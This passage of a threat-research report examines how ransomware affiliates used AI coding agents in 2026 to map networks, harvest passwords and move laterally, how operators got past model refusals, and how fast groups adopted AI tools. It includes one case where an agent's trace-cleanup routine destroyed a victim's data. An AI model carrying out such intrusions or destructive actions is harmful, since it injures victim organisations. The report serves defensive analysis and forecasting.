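SOCRadar linked its seven servers to affiliates of The Gentlemen and of INC, another ransomware brand. But The Hacker News traces all 8,257 AI messages, from 133 sessions, to a single directory. It describes one Russian-speaking attacker who broke into companies and supplied servers to partners in other ransomware operations, so one person or a small team may have produced the whole log. The log shows that agents worked on attacks for two brands, but not that either brand's core team had adopted them.

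The operator used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with commercial models from OpenRouter, a service that gives one account access to many companies' models. The operator wrote a set of instructions for each victim and reviewed every step the agent carried out. When a model refused, the operator overcame the refusal.

The attacks followed the usual sequence, beginning with flaws in internet-facing systems, mostly products for remote access and administration. The next steps inside the network were to search for accounts, try to gain administrator privileges, collect passwords and copy files, starting with finance, personnel, legal and executives' documents. AI also kept the notes on victims, stolen passwords and progress. This operator therefore had a working version of much of what Protagor had only proposed in The Gentlemen's chats.

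The operator's records link seven software flaws to the campaign, six of them with 2026 catalogue numbers. The operator was actively exploiting three, had prepared a fourth but had no confirmed break-in with it, and had only developed or noted the other three. The logs also record mixed results against large companies' endpoint detection software. Password reuse, an old problem, helped the operator most. In one case a single password opened the victim's remote login, servers, backups and security controls.

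It is unclear how many attacks succeeded. The 62 organisations are an estimate of targets, not victims. Ahmed counts 46 builds of the encryption software. If each was for a different victim, as on LockBit's website, the attackers had prepared to encrypt up to 46 networks. But some builds could be tests, or versions for different operating systems.

The log averages about 62 messages per session and two sessions per target. An operator who reads and approves every step can't run many attacks at once. The agent did the typing and supplied some of the expertise, but the operator still had to give the work almost as much attention.

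### Aur0ra's agents and their stolen passwords

Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group that became known in May 2026, gave its agents more freedom. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports what Sophos learned from files of the coding assistant Cursor, recovered in late August. The attackers gave the agents stolen logins, a connection into the network, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction.

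People still handled the first and last stages, breaking in and launching the encryption. In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages every account. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. Groups mostly name victims who haven't paid, so these listings are better evidence that the agents worked than that they brought in money.

The operators still had to correct the agents. One told an agent to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and to try "other, less noisy, methods". Repeated guessing sets off alarms, as an experienced intruder would know. An operator also told an agent to find the backup servers, which attackers want to destroy before they encrypt the victim's data.

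Two other firms, CloudSEK and Gambit Security, had published analyses in August. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) combines them. CloudSEK dates the activity on an exposed server to April through July 2026 and counts more than 20 organisations in nine countries. The AI agent did hands-on work against 10 targets, so it probably took part in under half of the attacks. Markovic notes that both firms apparently studied the same server, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

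The group's entry methods could be older than its software. The Hacker News describes one case in which attackers flooded an employee with email and then phoned, posing as the IT help desk. Black Basta was making the same kind of call in 2024.

At first Aur0ra used Anthropic's models almost exclusively. Later it added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Sophos suggests the change came as the group moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions, though refusals or cost could also explain it. The group overcame the models' refusals.

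Sophos also has high confidence that Aur0ra used AI to test whether its tools could get past endpoint detection software and then passed similar technology to its associates. Conti had employed a team of testers for that work. Aur0ra's testing is one of the few signs of a ransomware operation spreading the benefit of AI beyond the person who used it.

### A school network and the 47-second rewrite

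The evidence on 3AM, another ransomware brand, comes from the victim's side. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 3 November 2026), published by the security firm Bitdefender, reconstructs an affiliate's attack on a group of British schools. Apart from the encryption program and a few public hacking tools, the attacker used software that comes with Windows.

Bitdefender inferred that an AI model was involved from the timing and the mistakes. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, and changed one part of it 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker abandoned the approach and rewrote the command for a different Windows tool. Nine retries each came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, however large the change. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and the commands before the retries were two to sixteen minutes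 apart. This looks like a person choosing each task and a model handling the errors.

The attacker also contacted the schools' backup software in a way that didn't match its manual, a typical error for a model working from memory. The scripts came in numbered revisions and labelled their output.

The most fiddly work was linking the schools' separate networks so that an account in one could log in to another. One wrong setting breaks the link, so the work takes patience more than ingenuity. Baciu thinks a model suits such work, but calls this an interpretation, not a finding.

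Bitdefender never saw the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model was involved or whether a person was copying commands and error messages back and forth by hand. A gap of 40 seconds or more leaves time for that. An attacker could also have found a complete alternative command in a prepared manual like Conti's in 47 seconds, although a manual would be less likely to contain the invented details. There is therefore good evidence that a model wrote many of the commands, but weaker evidence that an agent ran them. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Bitdefender's phrase "first case of this kind", which in the original refers to the firm's own investigations.

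For comparison, an attacker in one of The Gentlemen's intrusions took 25 minutes to give up on one file-copying program and try another. The tasks differ, but the 3AM attacker seems to have gained time by recovering quickly from small failures.

### Azazel used AI for one victim

Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, ran his own leak site and kept the proceeds. CloudSEK found two of his servers open, with about 6 terabytes of data from more than two dozen victims in six countries. The researchers watched one theft in progress.

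AI played a small part. According to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026), he connected an AI coding assistant to a program controlling a machine inside one victim's network, to send commands through the assistant. One of his scripts used this channel to check that his ransom note had appeared in eight places on six of the victim's machines. CloudSEK had seen no earlier public report of a criminal using an assistant in this way. Muncaster reports that Azazel also used AI to manage his own servers and scanned the internet for other people's exposed AI assistants.

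None of this explains how he got in. He reached nearly all his victims with passwords and access keys that developers had left in their software build systems. At the one exception, a medical-imaging company, he exploited a flaw in an online service and then spent weeks moving through the network. CloudSEK rates the skill in that attack well above an ordinary affiliate's. Counting his two dozen victims as victims of AI-enabled ransomware would repeat the mistake behind Siegel and colleagues' 80% figure.

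### Agents left almost alone

The most automated of the criminal campaigns was an attack on hundreds of online shops, not ransomware. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a server that Gambit Security recovered from the operator, who wrote to the agents in Chinese. One open-source program looked for flaws, a second spent hours trying to exploit them, and a third took the operator's instructions and coordinated the work.

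The operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, an average of 7.5 per session. In one, the operator told the agent to "read the vulnerability report and start". The coordinating agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and the other two used the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek. Some models refused requests, but this didn't stop the campaign.

Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Gaining access usually took less than a day. Since July the campaign had taken at least 600,000 valid credit card records from two companies and planted card-stealing code on the websites of five companies. Gambit relied partly on the agents' claims, but it checked many of them against stolen data and infected websites and found them accurate.

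The $25 in the title is the average cost of AI models for 101 completed scans, which ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 each. If the September projects cost about the same, the operator spent about $100 for each company the agents got into, because roughly three in four projects produced no confirmed break-in. The operator probably spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI in total over seven weeks. Access brokers often charge thousands of dollars for one network, though a company network is worth more to a ransomware affiliate than a shop's website.

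The worst failure came after a successful break-in, when an agent's routine for removing its traces destroyed a victim's data. A thief who wants to keep collecting card numbers unnoticed has good reason to avoid that, but an operator who types a few prompts per target has little chance of preventing it.

### The Rhysida affiliate's handover notes

The most recent case became public on 29 November. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises CloudSEK's study of an open server that held builds of the Rhysida ransomware, attack tools, and data stolen from organisations in the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and Indonesia.

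This affiliate also used OpenCode. The agent did reconnaissance, built tools and continued the work across sessions, while a person set the targets and approved sensitive actions. Because a new session starts without any memory of the last, the operator kept handover notes in Russian for each target, listing the access already gained and the agent's rules, including not to test stolen passwords without permission. Each project also had files for the task, known facts and progress, which the agent had to read before continuing.

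These notes are the clearest sign of routine use in any of the ransomware cases, because someone trying out an agent for an afternoon wouldn't need a filing system. By contrast, The Gentlemen's members seem to have used AI out of individual habit, with no shared procedure.

Most of what the affiliate tried failed. A scan of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed hit. The affiliate built an exploit for another flaw but never found a target for it, and several rounds of password guessing found no valid login. The affiliate succeeded with previously leaked passwords, a default administrator password at a forestry company, and a flaw in the analytics program Metabase that some organisations hadn't patched. The Metabase flaw gave access to every database connected to the program, and the notes list more than 100 database connections.

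In early October the affiliate tried an employee's password at a Brazilian state court, but the login also required a second code. Rhysida named the court as a victim in November, and the court confirmed that files had leaked. CloudSEK has high confidence that this affiliate's activity is the most likely route for the break-in, so the second code may only have delayed it.

Analysts can still disagree about who the human operator was. Another firm, Hunt.io, had examined overlapping servers four days earlier and concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using tools written by Russians. CloudSEK cites the Russian notes and the Rhysida builds as evidence of a Russian speaker.

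### How the attackers got in

The agents' part in the break-in itself differed a good deal across these cases.

| Case | Way in | The agent's part in getting in |
|---|---|---|
| INC and The Gentlemen | Known flaws, reused passwords | Carried out steps that a person approved |
| Aur0ra | Stolen logins or an existing connection | None; people broke in first |
| Azazel | Keys left in build systems, one flaw | None reported |
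| Online shops | Flaws that the agents found | Nearly all of it |
| Rhysida | Leaked and default passwords, one unpatched flaw | Reconnaissance and tools |

The ransomware affiliates mostly broke in using the same methods as affiliates did before agents existed. IntelFusions concludes that the Rhysida affiliate's agent "just made it cheaper to keep pushing" on many targets at once. The failures fit this, because a person working by hand would probably not have checked hundreds of thousands of addresses for a possible hit. Agents replaced the skill of finding a way in only against the online shops, which were public websites that an agent can probe from outside for hours.

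### A change in practice or better visibility?

The Gentlemen's leaked chats end on 30 April 2026, less than six months before SOCRadar's report. In the chats, members mostly talked about AI or asked it questions, while the server logs show agents acting inside victims' networks. This difference may not mean that ransomware groups took up agents over the summer.

The activity on Aur0ra's server began in April, the same month Protagor wrote that he had no idea how to use a model on stolen files. Some affiliates were therefore ahead of others, and the public learned of the slower ones first. Anthropic had already described a criminal who used Claude Code across a whole extortion campaign in 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Sysdig reported on 1 July. Sysdig considers it the first documented ransomware operation in which an agent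 did the work from reconnaissance to encryption.

Visibility has improved. Few logs of this kind could exist before coding agents became common, and researchers now know to look for them. CloudSEK alone published the Aur0ra, Azazel and Rhysida servers within about three months. Similar reports came from outside ransomware. *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a campaign against four Ukrainian organisations, and *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) puts the number of agents at 51. In November, Google reported another exposed server, with AI software set up to look for flaws and run the exploits it drafted, according to *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (EconoTimes, 2026).

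But better visibility can't account for everything, because an agent works differently from a model that only answers questions. In March Wick asked a model for advice and stayed stuck. An agent connected to the network could have run the commands, read the errors and tried again, as something apparently did in the British schools. The Gentlemen's published chats contain no sign of an agent working this way, although the leak is incomplete and a member working alone with an agent might not have mentioned it.

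Affiliates or operators of at least five ransomware brands were using AI models during attacks between April and October. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) also reports signs that Qilin, one of the largest brands, was using AI. Affiliates move between brands, so these cases may not all be independent, but the activity is no longer limited to one unusual person.

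The records are much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Leaving aside Rhysida, they document agents at work against about 75 ransomware targets: SOCRadar's 62, Aur0ra's 10 and a few others. By KELA's figures, ransomware groups claimed roughly 3,300 victims worldwide in the first four and a half months of 2026, so the documented cases would be just over 2% of that. The true share must be higher, because most attackers lock their servers, but nobody knows how much higher. Logs from people who were using AI can't show what proportion of attackers use it, although Biasini writes that attackers' use of AI is "exploding".

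Some affiliates most likely began working with agents by the spring or early summer of 2026, and researchers discovered this in the autumn. The affiliates would have started a few months after forum members began coding with Claude in large numbers, and both groups used the same kind of software.

Skill seems to have mattered throughout. Biasini found that novices could make malicious tools that worked but had trouble improving them, while advanced users got far more out of the same models. He also found that safeguards gave little protection, whereas beginners on the forums complained that they couldn't get round them. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes one exception to the pattern on skill, a beginner whose agents breached 14 companies and who left serious gaps in his own security.

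These records exist because attackers left servers exposed, a mistake that is easy to fix. Attackers read reports about each other, as The Gentlemen showed by studying Black Basta's leaked chats. If fewer logs turn up in 2027, the cause could be that attackers secured their servers better, not that they used agents less.

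## How long adoption takes: an estimate from the record

The dates in leaked chats and server logs show when somebody left a trace of a tool, which may be long after they started using it. To estimate an adoption lag, we have to allow for what happened before the first leaked message, after the last one, and in chats that never leaked.

### Before the first message and after the last

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Black Basta's leaked messages start on 18 September 2023, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*. The leak has no messages from the 292 days between those dates, so even daily use of ChatGPT by every member could have gone unrecorded.

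The first dated use in the chats is the letter that NN sent to a worried employee on 21 February 2024, 448 days after the release. So 448 days is an upper limit, and the true lag to a first trial could be anything from zero to 448 days. Statisticians call such a date left-censored, meaning that the event happened on or before it. (The word has nothing to do with uncensored models.)

Analysts have published no dated episodes involving ChatGPT from the 156 days between the start of the window and NN's letter, which narrows this range a little. They have published four from between 21 February and 27 May 2024, or roughly one a month. If members had talked about ChatGPT that often from the beginning, about five episodes should have turned up before the letter, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%.

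Another 124 days pass after 27 May without a dated episode, though the whole group probably didn't give up ChatGPT that summer. The team was shrinking, and analysts were choosing good examples rather than counting every mention. We can reasonably infer that members talked about ChatGPT more from early 2024, but they may have started using it earlier.

The dated messages don't establish that Black Basta adopted generative AI quickly. They are compatible with both an early start that nobody recorded and a wait of more than a year. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Japanese security firm MBSD, nevertheless describes the group as "rapidly incorporating" the technology.

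A tool released while a group's chats are being recorded gives a much better measurement. If Tinker's "new GPT" was GPT-4o, for example, the group first mentioned it no more than 14 days after its release.

### A worked case: the uncensored Qwen model

The Gentlemen's chats include a similar case from 2026. On 7 April qbit shared an uncensored version of Qwen 3.5, which KELA identifies as an altered copy of the 35-billion-parameter model. *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model catalogue, dates Alibaba's hosted version to 25 February and also lists an Alibaba model with downloadable weights from 24 February.

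Nobody could have altered the model before Alibaba released it, so the lag to first mention was at most 41 or 42 days. The uncensored copy probably appeared some time after the original, which would make the lag shorter.

The leaked chats start in November 2025, so they cover the whole period from release to mention, but the surviving files may not include every room. Check Point Research places qbit's post in the group's information channel, which Ransom-ISAC lists as missing from its copy. Somebody may have mentioned the model earlier in a room that neither team has seen.

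The later stages are harder to measure. On 17 April, 51 days after the hosted version came out, Protagor suggested using an uncensored Qwen model to sort stolen files. The chats end on 30 April, day 64, and no published message reports a trial. The lag to trial is therefore right-censored, meaning the record stops before the event appears. Either the lag was longer than 64 days, or somebody tried the model without saying so where analysts could read it.

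The result also depends on the starting date. Uncensored models already existed in August 2023, when WormGPT's developer compared his service to them, and The Gentlemen first mentioned a model of this kind 32 months later. The six-week figure is more relevant for forecasting how criminals will respond to the next model. The 32-month figure better reflects how long uncensored models took to interest a working ransomware group, or at least this one, which did not exist until 2025.

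### What silence is worth

None of The Gentlemen's 3,366 leaked messages mentions a dark AI service. If they were a random sample of all the group's messages, we could say with 95% confidence that no more than about one message in 1,100 (0.09%) mentioned such a service. If a share *p* of all the messages mentioned one, the chance of finding no mention in the sample would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3,366</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,366.

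This ceiling is useful but looser than it may seem. Analysts describe about ten exchanges about AI in these chats, so finding no mention of a topic would rule out one that came up a third as often as AI in general, but not one that came up a tenth as often. Ransom-ISAC also reports that 273 of the messages are images without text, so a text search would cover only 3,093 messages and give a ceiling of 0.10%.

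A bigger problem with the calculation is that messages are not independent. Members talk in bursts, and someone who has never heard of a tool won't mention it however many messages they send. The largest room holds 782 messages, nearly a quarter of the total, all written by zeta88 or qbit.

The upper limit on adoption is far higher if the sample is the nine people in the leak. If none of them mentioned the tool, as many as 28% of such people could still be using it. If the sample is the four groups whose internal chats have leaked, and none of them mentioned it, up to 53% of groups could be using it. Both limits assume that every user would have mentioned the tool in a chat that leaked. If only one user in five did, silence from nine people would be consistent with any level of use.

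Black Basta's much larger leak shows how arbitrary the choice of unit is. With 196,045 messages, the ceiling on how often a topic comes up, if it never appears in the logs, is about one message in 65,000. Yoshikawa and colleagues count the same logs as about 1.34 million lines, which makes the ceiling nearly seven times lower without adding any information.

If a group's leaked chats never mention an expensive tool, that is fairly good evidence that the group didn't have it, provided the leak includes the room where members discussed money. GG approved Black Basta's purchases, for example, so a $200,000 exploit would probably have left a request, a price and an argument in the chats. The absence of messages about a free tool is very weak evidence, because a member could use a free chatbot on their own computer without asking for approval or money.

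### Why the messages are not a random sample

The rooms are not missing at random. Ransom-ISAC's copy lacks the rooms for tools and phishing, and messages in one surviving room alone mention the phishing room 21 times. Check Point Research's copy was less than 0.3% of the data the seller claimed to have, though much of the rest was probably files rather than conversation.

Some conversations were never on the server. SOCRadar's *Inside The Gentlemen Ransomware Leak* (2026) reports that members exchanged sensitive passwords through a separate encrypted messenger. In January zeta88 mentioned that newcomers were on an older chat server that was still running. If newcomers experimented more, as the less skilled forum members did after ChatGPT came out, the leak leaves out the people most likely to have tried AI early.

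The four groups are also a small and unusual sample, and each is in it because something went wrong. Anger prompted the Conti leak and, The Record reports, purportedly the Black Basta leak. Large organisations with many underpaid workers are probably over-represented, because they have more people who might leak out of anger than a careful team of two or three does.

The Gentlemen's chats leaked through a break-in at a hosting company, a kind of leak that depends less on the members' mood. Even so, zeta88 had written on 2 February about what to do if "rats" were on board again, so the group seems to have had an informer before.

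This could bias the lags in either direction. A group that picks a bad host or falls out over wages may be slow to organise anything, including a new tool, but it may also be quick to try things because nobody worries about security. The bias toward quick adoption is stronger in the server logs from autumn 2026, which come only from careless attackers.

Boasting can make adoption look earlier or more complete than it was. In February 2026 zeta88 wrote that he had put "about 800" through people who turn cryptocurrency into cash. Ransom-ISAC takes this as 800 bitcoin, or roughly $80 million, and warns that it may be exaggerated. Check Point Research reads it as about 800 transactions. Since two careful teams can read one number so differently, a remark such as "I built the panel in three days" is also limited evidence of how fast adoption happened.

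Slang and code names can make adoption look later than it was. Black Basta's members called one of the loaders they rented "Anubis". Trellix identified it as IcedID, a well-known piece of malware, from a security product's name for it and the way it started. A search for "IcedID" could have missed the rental. Similar words can also make adoption look earlier. The Russian word zeta88 typed for Claude is almost the same as the one qbit used for cloud services, so a simple search could count talk about internet tunnels as talk about AI.

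According to *Inside LockBit*, many of the 208 negotiation chats in LockBit's database contain no messages from the victim, so there were fewer than 208 conversations. The site also recorded visits by people who wrote nothing, and some chats had visitors for so long that researchers were probably logging in to look for news.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the best-dated cases from the chats and two cases involving coding agents from telemetry and server files. "At most" means the lag could be shorter, because the sources would not show earlier use. For products that had been on sale for years, the lag starts at the first recorded request.

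| Tool | Who | Available from | Trace in the record | Lag | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for a flaw in remote-access devices | Conti | October 2020 | Request in February 2021, flaw understood in June | 4 months to mention, 8 to understanding | In-house building |
| Endpoint detection software | Conti | Already on sale | Request in March 2021, deal in April | 1–3 months | Purchase |
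| Business database | Conti | Already on sale | Request in October 2021, in use by December | About 2 months | Routine use |
| ChatGPT | Black Basta | 30 November 2022 | 21 February 2024 | At most 448 days | Trial, probably habit for one developer |
| WormGPT | Black Basta | By 20 July 2023 | 6 October 2023 | About 11 weeks | First mention |
| Password collector | Black Basta | Already on sale | November 2023 | Same conversation | Purchase |
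| Published software flaws | Black Basta | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 | Days, for 11 products | Trial |
| Exploit for a Windows flaw | Black Basta | Patch in March 2024 | Signs from November 2023 | About 4 months before the patch | Use in attacks |
| GPT-4o, if Tinker meant it | Black Basta | 13 May 2024 | 27 May 2024 | At most 14 days | First mention |
| AI coding for a management panel | The Gentlemen | Improved models, winter 2025–26 | Probably January 2026 | 3–11 days to build | In-house building |
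| Uncensored Qwen 3.5 | The Gentlemen | After 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At most 42 days | First mention |
| Tools that disable security software | The Gentlemen | Each public demonstration | 2025–2026 | Often days | Routine use |
| Coding agent | Extortionist reported by Anthropic | February 2025 | By August 2025 | At most 6 months | Routine use |
| Coding agent | Aur0ra | February 2025 | April 2026 | At most 14 months | Routine use |

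The agent rows measure lag from the preview of Claude Code. Aur0ra used a different product, Cursor, so its lag is only roughly comparable. The first agent row also comes from a company that published its most notable cases, so the attacker in that row was almost certain to be an early adopter.

Attackers often mention a tool in chat but never adopt it. SOCRadar reports that The Gentlemen considered a free remote-control program built for security testers but rejected it because it had only a text console. They kept another free program, made for investigating break-ins, partly because its officially signed version rarely set off security software. Neither decision had much to do with how new the program was.

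Old tools also last a long time. SOCRadar found members referring to Conti's manual as training material more than four years after m1Geelka leaked it.

### Flaws as a yardstick

Software flaws are the only kind of tool with a long outside data series to compare with the chats. Mandiant publishes an average time to exploit, measured from the release of a patch to the first known attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. The 2023 average leaves out 15 extreme cases and would be 47 days with them included, so the direction of the series is more trustworthy than any single number in it.

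Mandiant's figure measures how long the first attacker anywhere takes to exploit a flaw, and for many flaws that attacker works for a government. A single ransomware group will usually take longer. Conti took about eight months to understand the flaw in the remote-access devices, when the average time to first exploitation was around six weeks. Its managers did not ask for a scanner until several months after the announcement, so most of the difference came from waiting rather than technical difficulty.

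Black Basta was much closer to the average. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that members discussed ways to exploit flaws within days of their disclosure. Garrity had found the same, but both studies used the same messages, and discussion comes before use.

Mandiant's average lag fell up to 2023, before AI models were much help with exploits, so AI can hardly explain the fall. Lags for flaws were already short by the time criminals had good coding models, which leaves less room for AI to shorten them. Attackers might still use AI to exploit more flaws or to find unpublished ones.

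### Ranges by stage

Groups were quick to first mention tools released while their chats were being recorded. The record supports a range from days for flaws to about six weeks for an uncensored model, though WormGPT took 11 weeks. ChatGPT's upper limit of 448 days is too high to narrow the estimate much.

The time to **trial** varies most. Black Basta's members tested some exploits within days or weeks, but the group's first dated use of ChatGPT came up to 15 months after its release. After two months, no published message from The Gentlemen's chats showed a trial of the Qwen model. Protagor had a use in mind for the model but still didn't know how to set it up.

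How long adoption takes depends on who is selling, if the group buys a tool, and on what it is making, if it builds one. Buying ordinary criminal products took minutes, while getting security software whose makers refuse to sell to criminals took one to three months. Black Basta took eight months to a year to build its own loader by hand and worked on its control program for two years. With AI, zeta88 built a web panel in three to 11 days. A panel is much easier to build than malware that has to hide from security software, so these figures should not be used as a before-and-after comparison.

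Routine use took days or weeks when the core team of The Gentlemen supplied the tool ready-made, and about two months when Conti bought an ordinary subscription. The range is wider for AI agents, from under six months for the extortionist in Anthropic's report to between 14 and 20 months for the ransomware affiliates found in 2026. Forum members took about three years to use AI coding routinely if counted from the release of ChatGPT, or a few months at most if counted from the release of the models they adopted.

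**Visible effect on results** has no reliable date for any AI tool in the leaked chats. The nearest candidate is The Gentlemen's growth. *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the group claimed slightly more than six times as many victims in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. The group was active for only four months of the earlier period, so its monthly rate rose about fourfold. It claimed 117 victims in June, nearly four times as many as in January.

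More affiliates were joining in the months after zeta88 built his panel, so these counts can't date any effect that the panel had.

### Have lags shortened?

The chats don't show that attackers have started mentioning new tools sooner. Tinker mentioned a new model within about two weeks of its release in 2024, and qbit shared one within six weeks in 2026. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the second involved a modified copy that somebody else had to make first. Criminals, like anyone who reads the news, were already hearing about new tools quickly.

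Conti took four months to exploit a flaw and Black Basta took days, but part of that difference comes from the choice of cases, since Conti could also move quickly when outsiders had done the hard part. Mandiant's series is better evidence that exploitation got faster, because it covers many flaws over several years.

The strongest sign that adoption is getting faster comes from the move from trying AI to using it routinely. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, individual Black Basta members were still using it only for scattered tasks. Some ransomware affiliates were regularly using agents inside victims' networks within 14 months of Claude Code's preview. The two products are different, though, since an agent can carry out some of the work itself.

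Agents were also worse in early 2025 than in 2026, so some of the 14-month lag may be due to the agents' quality rather than the criminals' slowness to adopt them. The leaks don't show how much, because nobody in the published messages explains why he started using an agent when he did.

Differences between attackers are at least as large as any change over time visible in the record. In spring 2026 Aur0ra was already running agents in its attacks, while Silent Ransom Group was paying people to walk into law offices.

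## What the record implies for forecasts of uplift from AI agents

Forecasting how much AI agents will help ransomware groups requires estimating what agents can do, which attackers can get them, how fast those attackers will adopt them, and which stage of an attack limits the results. Researchers have mostly measured what agents can do. The leaked chats and server logs are more useful for judging how fast attackers adopt a tool and what holds them back afterwards.

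Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes one network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model may do worse in a real company. Aur0ra's operators had to tell an agent to choose methods less likely to be detected.

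An error in any one estimate leads to an error in the forecast. If agents triple the output of every attacker who uses them, and those attackers carry out one attack in ten today, total output rises by 20%. A forecaster who got the tripling right but assumed that every attacker used agents would predict a rise of 200%.

### Scoring the NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both use British government terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, and "almost certain" means about 95% or more.

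| Forecast | Stated probability | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI raises the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Ransomware victims rose 50% in 2025 and payments fell 8% | Volume right, AI's part unproven |
| 2024: AI helps criminals get into networks and so adds to ransomware | Likely | Phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16% | Little sign of it |
| 2024: help with malware and exploits goes to people who are already capable | Highly likely | Coding help went mostly to people who could code | Mostly right |
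| 2025: most groups use or adapt available models | Almost certain | Nearly every documented case fits | Right |
| 2025: skilled criminals sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | Some such offers, but affiliates mostly used ordinary coding agents | Partly right |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | An agent ran a whole extortion attack in 2026 | Depends on "advanced" |

The NCSC wrote in 2024 that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test, because a criminal business that grew by recruiting more affiliates, as The Gentlemen did, would meet it without using AI.

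The 2024 document also contradicts itself about who would gain. Its table forecasts a moderate uplift in malware and exploits for novices, from a low base, and only a minimal one for organised criminal groups. But according to its text, any limited uplift there would go to attackers who were already capable. The record supports the text, since experienced coders such as zeta88 got far more out of AI than beginners on the forums.

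The NCSC made two other errors, in opposite directions. It expected every class of attacker to gain from using AI to pick out valuable data. One extortionist did this in 2025, but in April 2026 Protagor of The Gentlemen still had no idea how to set it up. The NCSC was right about what models could do but too early in expecting most groups to benefit. It underestimated the technology when it expected AI to give little or no help with moving through a victim's network. By the spring of 2026, agents were doing this for Aur0ra. The forecast assumed that no major breakthrough would come, and the NCSC said that this assumption needed regular review.

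The 2025 forecast of automation is harder to score. *SANS Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026* (DeGrazia, 2026) describes the JadePuffer attack, in which an agent broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and extorted the owner of the databases it reached. The agent worked with nobody at the keyboard and recovered from errors in seconds, much faster than the attacker in the British schools.

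Whether this attack was "advanced" is a matter of opinion, since the flaw had a 2025 catalogue number and should have been patched. The choice has a large effect on the forecast's Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. With "unlikely" taken as 30%, the NCSC scores 0.49 if JadePuffer counts and 0.09 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

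The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, a cyber-risk company, calls autonomous attacks of this kind "important warning shots" but argues that AI's clearest effects on risk may be less publicized. Most of the ransomware cases on the exposed servers fit the NCSC's other expectation, that skilled people would stay involved and automate parts of the work.

Some newer warnings are too vague to score. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The reported warning doesn't specify which measure should accelerate or by how much.

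### Models that put numbers on uplift

The most detailed public model comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine kinds of attack, two of them ransomware. It estimates the expected yearly loss from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

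In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the total slightly more than doubles, to about $41 million. Modest help with every factor can therefore increase damage more than a large improvement in one.

An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Five steps with a 60% chance each give a total of about 8%. Even a perfect tool for one of them would raise this to only about 13%.

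To estimate how AI changes these factors, the team used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). They asked cybersecurity experts how an AI system that could solve a given task would change each factor. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

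The best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine cases. For ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead and hinder attackers, but the fall is doubtful because they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the averages down. For attacks on small companies, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

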